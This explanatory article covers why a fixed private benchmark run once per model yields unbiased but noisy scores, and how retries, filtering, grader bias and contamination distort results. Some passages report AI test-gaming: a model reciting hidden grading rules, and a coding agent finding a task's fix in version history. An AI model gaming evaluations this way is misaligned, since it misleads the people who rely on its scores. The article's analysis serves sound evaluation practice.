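# Running a fixed private benchmark once per model: why the result is usable and when a single run misleads

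## What people do when they keep a benchmark of their own

A benchmark for language models is a set of questions or tasks and a way of grading the answers. Companies, universities and research groups publish the well-known ones. Many people who follow AI also keep a small one of their own, made up of a few prompts (questions or instructions) that they give to each new model as it comes out. In the strictest version, the prompts never change, nobody else sees them, and every model gets one attempt at each. No single paper explains why such a small test should be useful, so the reasoning comes partly from practitioners' accounts and partly from ordinary sampling statistics.

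The most famous example is a public one that the software developer Simon Willison began in October 2024, when he asked 16 models to "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". An SVG is a picture stored as a text file of shapes and coordinates, so a model that only writes text can produce one. In *Pelicans on a bicycle*, Willison (2024) said he chose the prompt because he likes pelicans and was fairly sure that no such files existed yet for a model to have learned from. He was still using the prompt in late November 2026.

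The journalist Kelsey Piper kept her benchmark secret. She showed models a complicated middlegame chess position labelled "mate in one", meaning that a single move wins immediately. The position had no such move. Models learn from many chess puzzles, and every puzzle with that label has a solution, so they are strongly inclined to invent one. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini-high became the first model to pass, after reasoning for 7 minutes and 55 seconds, and Piper then made the test public. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes her account in *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*. Piper wanted to know whether a model could question its premises, and wrote that an AI that can't "will always be limited". Sutton (2025), in *Question the Premise*, identifies that passage as her central point.

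In *My benchmark for large language models*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2024) released nearly 100 tests taken from his own past conversations with models. The tasks include rewriting a Python function in faster C, explaining what some obfuscated code does, and naming the encoding of a block of data. A program runs any code the model writes and checks the result. Carlini didn't tune his prompts to get the best results from a model, because he wanted to know what happens when he just types his question.

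Organisations also keep benchmarks of their own. The research group Epoch AI has 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, which it won't name. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) also withholds the prompt, the positions and the models' transcripts, to make it harder to prepare a model for the test. Real Python, a site that teaches Python programming, borrowed Willison's idea and asks each model to "Write a Python turtle program that draws a python reading a book" (turtle is a simple drawing module). It also sets four other small tasks, and by late November 2026 the series covered 27 models.

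Few of these are private, fixed and limited to one attempt all at once.

| Benchmark | Private? | Fixed? | One attempt per prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willison's pelican | No | Yes, one prompt | Now one drawing per reasoning level, so several per model |
| Piper's chess question | Until April 2025 | The trick, yes; perhaps not the board | Unclear |
| Carlini's tests | No | No, he designed it to grow | Not stated |
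| Epoch AI's mystery game | Yes | Yes, 100 positions | Not stated |
| Real Python's tasks | No | Yes | Stated for one of the five tasks |

The table probably makes the strict version look rarer than it is. People who keep their prompts completely private have little to publish, so the recorded cases overrepresent people who share theirs.

### How a model draws an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and goes round again until the answer ends. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the random pick favours the high scores. With $z_i$ for the score of token $i$ and $T$ for the temperature, the probability of picking token $i$ is

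$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A low temperature makes a model's answers more repetitive, but not necessarily more accurate. Willison's page of posts tagged "evals" describes a project by a blogger called henry, who gives a model the latitude and longitude of a point on the globe and lets it reply only "Land" or "Water". Suppose the point is on land, and at temperature 1 a model answers "Land" with probability 0.6 and "Water" with probability 0.4. With the same scores, the probability of "Land" is 0.69 at temperature 0.5 and 0.55 at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the model answers "Land" practically every time, but it would answer "Water" just as consistently if that word had started with the higher score. The forum post *i built a tiny ollama benchmark then a variance test flipped the ranking* reports a real case in which a small model at temperature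 0.2 returned the same faulty output, byte for byte, on two runs out of three.

Most answers run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and each random pick changes the scores for everything after it. A slightly different fourth word can lead to a different plan for the bicycle. Nobody could list all the answers a model might give to the pelican prompt, but each has some probability, and together they make up the prompt's output distribution. Add up the probabilities of all the answers that the grader would accept and the total is the success probability,

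$$p = \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} P(y \mid \text{prompt, settings}).$$

From here on, the example is a single prompt with p = 0.6, so about sixty of a hundred separate attempts at it would pass.

Usually the tester can't see p. Some models report their token probabilities, and for those henry read off the relative weight of "Land" and "Water". For the others, he asked four times at temperature 1 and took the share of each answer. This is a fair but coarse estimate, since four attempts can only give 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent and the true value here is 60.

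Mowshowitz also reports a small experiment by Nathan Labenz, who gave OpenAI's o3 a tic-tac-toe position in which X and O had opened in adjacent corners. On the first try, the model wrote programs to analyse the game and found every winning move, but it failed on the second and third. If Labenz had stopped after one try, he would have recorded a pass. Three tries don't settle much either. A model that solves the problem 60 per cent of the time would succeed exactly once in three tries 29 per cent of the time, so Labenz's result is also consistent with a model that usually solves the problem.

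The words "and settings" in the formula also matter, because a model's success probability depends on the prompt and everything else in the input. After Piper published her chessboard question, one user found that Google's Gemini could solve it with the phrase "loosen rigid prior" in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's message). Claude 3.7 reportedly solved it when somebody included a link to a blog post about an LSD trip. A success probability for Claude 3.7 on that question therefore means little without a description of what else was in the conversation.

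### Noisy is different from biased

Suppose a tester gives a model the p = 0.6 prompt once and records 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Neither record equals the true value of 0.6, but if a thousand people each did this separately, their records would average about 0.6, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. Bias is the gap between the long-run average and the true value, so here it is zero. Variance measures how widely the separate records scatter around their average. For a single attempt it is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 here, close to its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5.

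If every tester retries after a failure and records the better result, a zero requires two failures in a row. That happens with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the recorded scores average 0.84. The variance falls to about 0.13, which means the testers agree with one another more than before, but their average is 0.24 too high. Adding a thousand more testers who work the same way would only bring the average closer to 0.84. This is selection bias, because which result gets recorded depends on how the attempts came out.

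Willison's recent practice is a mild and open case of this. New models often have several reasoning levels, which set how much they reason before answering, and he now draws a pelican at each. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in November 2026, his page of posts tagged "pelican-riding-a-bicycle" shows what he calls "the best result I got", from the second-highest of five levels. The highest level used 128,000 tokens and returned no picture. He discloses this and links to the full set, so he misleads nobody, but a reader who looks only at that picture sees the best of five attempts. The number of attempts also varies by model, since Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has three levels and Meta's Muse Ember has six.

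With only one drawing per level, you also can't separate the effect of the level from luck. Willison (2026) was surprised that Muse Ember's pelicans didn't get steadily better as the level went up, and that the "high" setting failed to return a complete file. Perhaps the setting does little for drawing, but single drawings would look much the same if it did help and the range of quality overlapped across the six levels.

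The case for the strict routine then goes like this:

1. The tester settles the prompts before seeing any answer from the new model, so the choice of prompts can't depend on how that model does.
2. Each model gets the same number of attempts at each prompt, namely one.
3. Every attempt counts, including the ones that crash or come back empty.
4. Each prompt therefore adds a 1 to the total with exactly its own success probability, and the expected score is the average of those probabilities.

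For a set of $n$ prompts with success probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and a score $S$, the share of prompts that the model passes,

$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i.$$

This holds for any number of prompts, even one, and even if the prompts differ in difficulty or are related to each other. Adding prompts reduces the scatter around the average, and the standard error is the usual measure of how much scatter remains.

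Step 3, which allows each model one attempt, prevents most of the bias because it leaves the tester no attempts to choose between. If a tester keeps only the best attempt, a model with more attempts gains an advantage unrelated to its ability. Unequal numbers of attempts would not bias the scores if the tester averaged each model's attempts. A model given five attempts would just have a less noisy score than a model given one.

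Real Python's series has an example of step 3. The card for Claude Opus 5 is labeled "script error", and the site left it that way. The site also mentions retries in its notes on timing but doesn't explain what triggers them. Retrying after a dropped connection is harmless unless something in the answer caused the drop. Retrying because the snake looked ugly would be the 0.84 procedure.

### Two things a score could be estimating

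The average in the formula covers only the prompts in the set. Sometimes that is all a tester wants, as when someone has a model write the same weekly report from the same template and cares about that one prompt. More often, the prompts represent a wider group, and the tester wants to know the average success probability over all prompts of that kind, most of which they will never write down.

A model's performance on one prompt can be far from its average over similar prompts, even if nobody cheats. A model might have p = 0.6 on the pelican and average 0.3 over every combination of animal and machine, because pelicans on bicycles happen to suit it. A thousand more pelicans would give a very precise estimate of the 0.6 but no information about the 0.3, which can only be estimated with other prompts. In a November 2025 project that Willison describes, Tom Gally used Claude's help to write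 30 prompts on the pelican pattern, including an octopus operating a pipe organ and a starfish driving a bulldozer, and gave them to nine models.

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), a public benchmark related to its mystery game, consists of 100 positions from a program that could generate any number of others. This gives "all prompts like these" an unusually concrete meaning, namely whatever else the program might have produced. Epoch AI gave human players randomly chosen puzzles from the 100, and these happened to be harder than the full set. AI models scored 5.4 percentage points lower on them on average. Differences like this are prompt-sampling variation, while run-to-run variation occurs when the same model repeats the same prompts under the same settings.

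Whether a score applies to the wider population of prompts depends on how the prompts in the set were chosen. The programmer Edward Yang (2025), in *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark*, adds a task to his collection only after a leading model has failed it. This suits his purpose of having problems that are neither trivial nor hopeless. But the p = 0.6 prompt has a 40 per cent chance of entering such a collection after a single attempt, and if Yang counted that first failure as the model's score, the model would get zero on a task it usually solves. A fresh run avoids this error, but the collection still doesn't represent his work, since he says that models can answer most of his one-shot questions, and those never get in. The collection also overrepresents the weak spots of whichever models he was using, which puts those models at some disadvantage against a new one.

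None of the four steps depends on keeping the prompt secret. One run of a published prompt is still an unbiased estimate of p, the model's success probability on that prompt. But publication can undermine the inference to other prompts, because a developer can train a model on the known question and raise p on that question alone. *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (Castillo, 2026) tested this suspicion about the pelican prompt and found no evidence for it. Piper relied on the inference to other prompts more than most, because she was using a chess problem to judge whether a model would question false premises in general.

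## How a fixed set of prompts and a fixed number of attempts prevent selective reporting

Researchers who run experiments on people often preregister them, which means committing to their hypotheses and method of analysis before they collect any data. The commitment only works because the data don't exist yet. With a language model that has already been released, a researcher can run the analysis, look at the answer, adjust something and run it again. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) therefore proposes committing to an analysis before the next model comes out. Someone with a fixed private benchmark does much the same thing informally, because they chose the prompts and the number of attempts before the model came out. This prevents them from choosing either based on the model's results, but other choices need extra precautions.

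### Keeping the best answer

Suppose a model solves a prompt with probability p, and the tester tries it k times and shows the best answer. If the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of having a success to show is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model with p = 0.3 has a probability of 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.83, of succeeding at least once in five attempts. A model with p = 0.5 that gets one attempt succeeds half the time. On 20 such prompts, the weaker model would show about 17 successes and the stronger one about 10.

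Selective reporting usually happens when the first answer looks broken, and the tester assumes a glitch and tries again. Few people would knowingly run a prompt five times and hide four of the answers. Retrying this way turned a true 0.6 into a recorded 0.84 in the earlier example. If the tester allows up to five attempts and stops at the first success, they record a success whenever at least one of the five would have succeeded. At p = 0.3, that gives the same 0.83 as running all five and keeping the best, but takes only 2.8 attempts on average. Someone doing this could honestly say that they rarely needed more than a few tries.

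Retrying also helps weak models more than strong ones, since only a failure triggers it. One retry raises a success probability p of 0.3 to 0.51 and a p of 0.9 to 0.99, so the gap shrinks from 60 percentage points to 48. That is still tolerable if every model gets the same number of retries. (Giving every model k attempts and counting any success is a legitimate measure called pass@k, but it doesn't estimate p.) It's worse if the tester retries a famous model more readily than an obscure one, because a blank answer looks like a server problem when the model is famous and like the best it can do when it isn't.

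*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists choices that researchers can bend towards the result they expect, including the number of samples, the metric, and how to handle refusals and missing answers. Allowing one attempt per prompt fixes the number of samples, but the tester also needs a rule for what counts as an attempt, such as "retry only if the connection fails before any text arrives".

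Scores on a continuous scale inflate in the same way. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes repeated attempts to improve a harness, the program that passes prompts and tools to a model and collects its output. Each round produced two candidate versions, and the researchers kept a candidate if it scored well enough. Three of the versions they kept had scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323, but scored 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when measured again, about 0.03 lower on average. Each lucky score also became the standard for the next candidate, which made harmless changes look harmful.

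### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Developers can select among models as well as among answers. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors submit a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score much like a chess rating. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million of these comparisons and found that some companies had tested many unreleased variants of a model and published only the score of the one they preferred. They counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, 10 from Google between January and March 2025, and none from academic labs.

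In the researchers' simulation, the best of 20 variants scored about 50 points more than a single submission. They also tested multiple submissions on the real leaderboard. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

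Arena replied that any developer may test variants, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped. Its own simulation put the advantage at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and showed it shrinking as new votes arrive. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the 50-point simulation mixes differences in quality between variants with luck in their scores. If the variants differ in quality, a developer who picks the best one deserves the higher score, and only the part that comes from picking a lucky score is bias.

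Arena is right about this distinction, which makes the 50 points a poor estimate of the bias. The overlapping margins are a weaker defence, because a developer could still have published the copy that scored 1069 and withdrawn the identical one that scored 1052. If the margins of roughly ±21 points are 95 per cent intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11. With normally distributed errors, the better of two identical copies would then land about 6 points above its true score on average, and the best of 27 a little over 20 points above. Arena's smaller figure presumably reflects more votes per variant, which would reduce the noise. The main disagreement is about how noisy the scores still are when people first read them. Arena promised that if more than 10 variants were in testing at once, it would mark a score "provisional" until that score had 2,000 fresh votes. That should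 help, because the fresh votes played no part in choosing the variant.

A private benchmark gives its owner a fresh measurement without any special arrangement. A developer may well have picked a variant that scored high on Arena by chance, but that luck won't raise its score on someone else's unpublished prompts.

The routine doesn't prevent selection among testers, though. If 200 people each run ten prompts on a new model that solves each prompt half the time, about two will see nine or ten passes and about two will see nine or ten failures. If only those four post their results, readers will see only extreme scores for a model that passes half the time, even though all 200 people followed the routine. A private score is therefore better evidence for the benchmark's owner than for strangers, unless the owner reports the results for every model, including the unremarkable ones.

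### Eight months of the same image prompts

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University and a sceptic about image generation, reran a fixed set of prompts and reported fewer failures the second time. In the title of a 2022 report, he had called the image generator DALL-E 2 "really lousy at body parts". In November 2024 he gave ChatGPT-4o ten prompts from that work and seven from an article by Gary Marcus, another critic of the field. They asked for images such as a rabbit with four ears, a violin with no bridge and a bicycle with no wheels. Davis (2024), in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, recorded 11 of the 17 as failures. Davis (2025), under the same title, repeated all 17 in July 2025 and found four failures.

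In both rounds, Davis gave the model three chances at each prompt. After a wrong image he described what was wrong with it, so the tries weren't independent and the formula for the best of k doesn't apply exactly. A pass means "right within three tries, with help". The rounds can still be compared because the allowance was the same. Davis broke the rule in 2024 by asking a fourth time for the coffee cup with holes and for the labelled ladder, but he counted both as failures. His notes for 2025 suggest that about 11 of the 17 images were right on the first try, so a stricter rule would have given a lower score.

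The model had also failed in 2024 on all four of the prompts it failed in 2025, so it went from 6 passes to 13 by gaining seven prompts and losing none. If only luck had changed the results, each of those seven changes would have been equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and all seven would have been gains about once in 128 times. Seventeen prompts are few, but this is decent evidence of improvement.

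While testing the prompt about a bike's pedals, Davis noticed that the model had trouble showing both of them, so he wrote a new prompt about that. The model failed it three times, and he listed it separately. If he had replaced the seven newly solved prompts with seven new failures like this one without saying so, the score would have stayed at 6 out of 17, and he could have reported no progress. Instead, he kept the original set and wrote that ChatGPT was "very substantially improved".

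### Prompts that a model has already failed

Building a benchmark out of failures, as Edward Yang does, makes sense because a prompt that every model passes is useless for comparing them. But also counting the failure that got a prompt into the set as the old model's score can cause a large error.

Suppose a tester tries a large pool of prompts once each on an old model and keeps the ones it fails. Suppose also that the model's success probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1. A prompt with success probability p enters the set with probability 1 − p, and averaged over the pool this is one half. Dividing by that half gives the distribution of p among the prompts that got in,

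$$f(p \mid \text{failed once}) = 2(1-p).$$

If the tester now runs the same model again, its expected score is

$$\int_0^1 p \cdot 2(1-p)\,dp = 2\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-\tfrac{1}{3}\right) = \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

With a pool of 300 prompts, the model would fail about 150, and on a second run it would pass about 50 of those. If someone released the identical model under a new name, the tester would see its score on those 150 prompts jump from 0 to 33 per cent. This is called regression to the mean. Cases picked for an extreme result tend to be less extreme when measured again, because the first result was partly luck.

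The figure of one third assumes an even spread. In general, the second score is the average of p(1 − p) over the pool divided by the average of 1 − p. If the model always passes some prompts and always fails the rest, the second score is zero, so there is no problem. If every prompt has p = 0.6, the second score is 60 per cent. Requiring more failures helps only slowly. With an even spread, prompts failed m times in a row have an average success probability of 1/(m + 2), which is 25 per cent after two failures and still 14 per cent after five.

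Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, measured this effect by reanalysing SkillsBench, a benchmark that runs coding agents with and without "skills" (folders of instructions that the agent can load), with at most three runs each way. In the cases they picked because skills seemed to do harm, the average loss was 56.2 points on the runs used to pick them and 9.9 points on other runs. They also tested a rule that used the agent's score without skills to decide whether to load them. The rule appeared to gain 2 to 3 points in the logs, but it appeared to gain 4 to 7 points after they shuffled the labels on the runs so that skills could no longer have any effect.

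A fresh run avoids this error. *Phantom Gains* (2026) selected problems that a model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time in eight attempts, then discarded those results and measured a new baseline from 128 more attempts. Someone with a small private set can simply run the old model once more on the finished set and record the result, whatever it is.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of filtering on a large scale to build a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. Each question was first tested on several leading models. A short-answer question moved on only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts left about 13,000 questions for human experts to review. The organisers then ran the filter models again on the finished set, and the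 scores ranged from 2.7 per cent for GPT-4o to 8.0 per cent for o1. Phan and colleagues attribute these scores to noise in the models' answers and warn that small rises near zero are not strong evidence of progress. The scores are well below the 14 per cent expected after five failures if success rates were evenly spread, so most of the questions were probably beyond those models.

The filter models remain at a disadvantage against newcomers even after a fresh run. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Benchmarking is Broken* that the exam unfairly penalises the models used in the filtering and favours any new one. They describe every question as one that all the filter models failed, which is stricter than the actual rule for multiple choice, but their argument doesn't depend on that. With the same even spread as before, suppose a new model is exactly as good as the old one overall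 but has unrelated weak spots. On the prompts that the old model failed once, the new model would average 50 per cent and the old one, run afresh, 33. The filter accounts for the whole 17-point difference. If the same prompts are hard for both models, the gap disappears. Real pairs of models should fall somewhere in between.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) filtered language-understanding tests against several models, one at a time, and found that the ranking changed with the choice of filter. Some of that change may have been noise, since all the models scored within a narrow range on the hardest versions. Still, a tester comparing two models would do better to pick prompts from their own work without looking at how either model does on them. If those prompts are too easy, the tester can filter them with a third model.

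### When every question has the same right answer

Choosing prompts before seeing any results guards against selection, but a fixed set can still be a bad one. In the best-known example, from July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, partly by asking whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4 was right 97.6 per cent of the time in March and 2.4 per cent in June.

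The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, and they tested the same versions on 500 composite numbers, each a product of two primes. The March version almost always answered that a number was prime, whether it was or not, and the June version almost always answered that it was composite. The model's default guess had changed, but Narayanan and Kapoor judged the two versions "equally awful" at the task.

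Chen, Zaharia and Zou then added 500 composite numbers. The revised *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) reports a fall in accuracy from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, much smaller than the original fall of 95 points. Some decline probably remained because of the kind of composites they used. They drew them at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, so more than half were even, and in March GPT-4 could tell from the last digit that an even number wasn't prime. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded every number with a factor below 30. GPT-4's ability to recognise primes therefore appeared to collapse, decline moderately or stay about the same, depending on which composites were in the set.

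Repeating the test would not have exposed this, however many times it was done. The original test had 500 prompts, with randomness set very low. Balancing the right answers between "prime" and "composite" helps a lot, because a model that always says "composite" then scores 50 per cent instead of 0 or 100. Kelsey Piper's chess puzzle has a similar weakness, because a model that objected to every puzzle would pass it. Adding a second board that does have a mate in one would catch such a model.

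### Grading without knowing the name

The strict routine doesn't specify who grades the answers. This hardly matters when a program checks them against a known result, but when a person judges whether a drawing is good, the tester's expectations can bias the score, always in the same direction.

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, ran a controlled test of how authorship labels affect judgments of style, with 556 participants. Participants compared a passage by the French writer Raymond Queneau, in English translation, with one by GPT-4, and chose which better matched a given style. They chose the AI passage 55.3 per cent of the time without labels, 47.8 per cent with correct labels and 61.5 per cent with swapped labels. The passages were the same throughout, so the 13.7-point difference between correct and swapped labels came from the labels alone.

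Having another model do the grading doesn't solve the problem. The 13 models that Haverals and Martin tested in the same way shifted by 34.3 points, and the pattern persisted when the researchers turned off the randomness in the models' answers. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) used the names of actual AI models as labels. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judged 30 short blog posts that the same three models had written. Posts labelled "Claude" did better and posts labelled "Gemini" did worse, whichever model had written them. Claude voted its own posts best 60 per cent of the time when they carried its name, and 18 per cent when they carried Gemini's. The sample was small and the judges were models, so the study can't show how much a famous name would sway a human tester, but together with the experiment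 on people, it makes some effect seem likely.

Even a document's filename can change the mark a model gives it. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had three models mark four of his own documents and varied only the filename, for instance "Document_from_Claude" or "Document_from_Chen". The average effect was typically 0.1 to 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, but for one document and one judge, marks differed between labels by as much as 0.85 points. The direction of the effect changed from document to document, so a tester couldn't correct for it by subtracting a known bias. Popov collected 152 marks for every combination of judge, document and label, which rules out chance as the explanation for the larger shifts and shows that collecting more marks wouldn't have removed them.

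Clinical trials have the same problem. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a review of earlier research, found that assessors who knew which treatment a patient had received exaggerated its benefits when the outcome was a matter of judgement. The difference was negligible when the review pooled subjective and objective outcomes. A later review, *The impact of blinding on trial results*, also found signs of exaggeration but rated most of the evidence as low in certainty. For a private benchmark, this suggests that hiding the model's identity from graders matters more for drawings and essays than for code scored by tests.

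Blind grading is easy to arrange, even for one person. A short script saves each answer under a random code, removes any mention of the model's name, and shuffles the new model's answers with stored answers from older models. The tester grades them all before looking up the codes. Regrading the old answers also shows whether the tester has become stricter or more lenient since last time. The blinding won't be perfect, because people who use these models every day may recognise their style.

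A rubric, a written list of what an answer must contain, limits the grader's freedom further. For the pelican, it might give one point each for a file that opens, two wheels joined by a frame, a recognisable beak, and a bird sitting on the bicycle. The tester should write it before seeing the new model's answers, to avoid the temptation to drop the beak requirement when a favourite model's drawing lacks one. In the study by Saraf and colleagues, false labels moved votes for the best post by up to 50 points but moved ratings for coherence, informativeness and conciseness by at most 12. That comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of itemised ratings, because a tiny change in opinion can flip a whole vote, but it is still some evidence for using rubrics.

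Davis's records show how judgments can shift without a rubric. In November 2024 he asked for a gold airplane with purple wings and called the first image "close", the second worse, and the third correct "if one counts the back stabilizers as wings". In July 2025 he described the first image as arguably correct. The change didn't affect his count of failures, but under a rule of one attempt it could have turned a failure into a pass. A rubric line about engines and stabilisers would have settled whether the first image passed.

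A rubric can be wrong, and the error then applies to every model. Zhang and Long found a SkillsBench task that asks for the distance between an earthquake and a plate boundary and accepts only answers within 0.01 kilometres of the reference. Three reasonable map projections give distances of 3,553, 3,878 and 4,153 kilometres. Only the middle figure passes, and the prompt doesn't specify a projection. A model that happens to use the expected projection would repeatedly beat an equally good one that doesn't. A tester who finds such a flaw can still correct the rubric if they have kept all the old answers and regrade them for every model, not just the one that prompted the complaint.

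## What keeping the prompts secret protects against

Keeping the prompts secret protects against contamination, which happens when a test's questions or answers reach a model through its training data or during the test. A contaminated score may still be accurate for the prompt tested, but it does not reliably predict how the model would do on others.

### How a published prompt can raise a later score

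In the simplest case, the model copies a published answer. Somebody posts a question with its answer, a developer's crawler collects the page, and training makes the model more likely to produce the text on that page. When the question comes up again, the model can reproduce the answer from memory.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which are trained to continue text but have not yet been turned into assistants. Each model got a few solved examples and one question from a public test, and could keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, in order and with their answers, and reproduced a typo. It reproduced 96 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a well-known programming test, together with the reference solutions, while DeepSeek's model reproduced 9 per cent.

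The researchers then recalculated the scores with every recited question marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models, so its original lead means very little. The lower score isn't an accurate measure of its ability either, because ERNIE could probably have solved some of the recited problems without having seen them, and it may have memorised others that it didn't recite.

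Developers try to remove test questions from their training data, mostly by searching for matching strings of text. This misses questions that ask the same thing in other words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3. They found a reworded duplicate of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and no standard filter removed more than 6.5 per cent of the duplicates they found.

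They also trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles told as stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half left out of training. It didn't rise on a related test of detective puzzles, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance on that test, so the comparison is weak. When duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, their estimate of the natural rate, accuracy on the questions left out of training still rose by 10 to 11 points. A tester who writes new puzzles in the style of MuSR would therefore probably see some of the same inflation, even if nobody else has read them.

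A developer can also tune a model towards a known test without using any of its questions, by writing similar tasks or guessing what the grader rewards. A score that drops when the tasks change slightly is one sign of this. On 89 coding tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in 83.8 per cent of attempts at the original versions and 68.0 per cent of attempts at versions with altered requirements or starting code. Part of that drop may have come from alterations that made the tasks harder.

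A music task in another benchmark gave more specific evidence. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included the four vocal ranges that the hidden grading program checks, although the task doesn't mention them. The model could have learned those ranges from a music textbook, but it listed unstated grading rules on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for its predecessor.

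### Did it happen to the pelican?

Simon Willison's pelican prompt has been public since 2024, so all of this could have happened to it. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (2025), he argues that he would catch a lab that trained on it, because he would test any suspiciously good model on other creatures and vehicles. He also cites a denial from an OpenAI employee.

Castillo ran this kind of check on seven models in July 2026, combining eight animals with six vehicles to make 48 prompts. Each model drew every combination three times, making 1,008 drawings in all, and another model rated the animal, the vehicle and the action from 1 to 5. The pelican on a bicycle came 42nd of 48. That could just mean pelicans and bicycles are hard to draw, so Castillo also estimated whether any lab did better on that pair than expected, given the difficulty of each pair and how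 well the lab drew pelicans and bicycles in general. No lab had a statistically significant advantage. The largest was 0.35 points, for GLM-5.2, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about one time in eight.

The experiment could have missed a substantial boost. The margins of error were about 0.6 points either way on a five-point scale, so a real boost of 0.6 would show up as significant only about half the time. Castillo also measured each lab against the average of all seven. If all seven had trained on the prompt to the same extent, the higher scores would have been attributed to the pair being easier to draw, and no lab would have shown a boost. A large shared boost seems unlikely, though. Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals and bicycles fifth of the six vehicles, so the pair's rank of 42nd is roughly what we would expect without one.

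The MuSR result suggests another way that practice on pelicans could go undetected. If it also improves the comparison drawings, such as otters on scooters, the pelican doesn't stand out. Castillo acknowledges that the test can't detect a lab that practises SVG drawing in general, as Google openly does. That practice does make the model better at drawing, so the result misleads only someone who treats the pelican as a sign of general ability.

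### A comparison of public and private problems

*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) presents a benchmark of 820 reasoning problems, 615 public and 205 private. The researchers tested 47 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning level, and scored the two parts separately. The two sets of scores correlated at about 0.97, so both parts ranked the configurations in almost the same order.

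All 820 problems were still private when the models took the test, so this result shows only that the two parts measure much the same thing, not that publication does no harm. It is a useful baseline because, if a future model does clearly better on the public part, contamination is a likely explanation.

The future comparison will also miss some contamination. If training on the public problems also raises scores on the private ones, as happened between the two halves of MuSR, no gap will appear. The correlation alone would also miss contamination that raised every model's public score by the same amount, since that leaves the correlation unchanged. Patel and colleagues plan to check the gap for each model separately, which is better. Someone with 20 prompts could publish ten and make the same comparison, but only a very large gap would stand out from chance.

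### What secrecy leaves open

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) divides contamination into five types by what would prevent each, and argues that a private test set prevents only the first. The examples below apply these types to a personal benchmark.

| Type | What reaches the model | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The question, in any wording | The prompt and its answer appear on a forum | Keeping the prompt secret |
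| Derivative | The source of the question | The tester wrote a quiz question from a public article | Questions that combine several sources |
| Temporal | An outcome that was unknown when the tester wrote the question | A question about who will win an election, put to a model trained after the vote | Questions whose outcome is still unknown when training ends |
| Distributional | Practice on the same kind of question | A new puzzle that follows a familiar pattern | Altering names, numbers and irrelevant details, and comparing scores |
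| Acquired | The answer, during the test | A coding agent finds the fix in the project's version history | Isolating the model and reading the record of what it did |

Temporal contamination is a particular problem for a prompt set that never changes. A forecasting question written in 2025 tests forecasting only until the event happens. Later models may have been trained on the result, which would raise their scores even if they're no better at forecasting.

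Patel and colleagues give a good example of dealing with familiar patterns. They took the old puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river and added weight limits that make the textbook solution fail, so a model that recites it gets the puzzle wrong.

Keeping a personal benchmark secret seems to prevent slightly more than direct contamination. A developer who doesn't know the test exists can't deliberately write practice material for it, and an agent with web access can't find an answer key that nobody has posted. But the training data may still include many similar questions, and the agent may still find the answer in an ordinary article.

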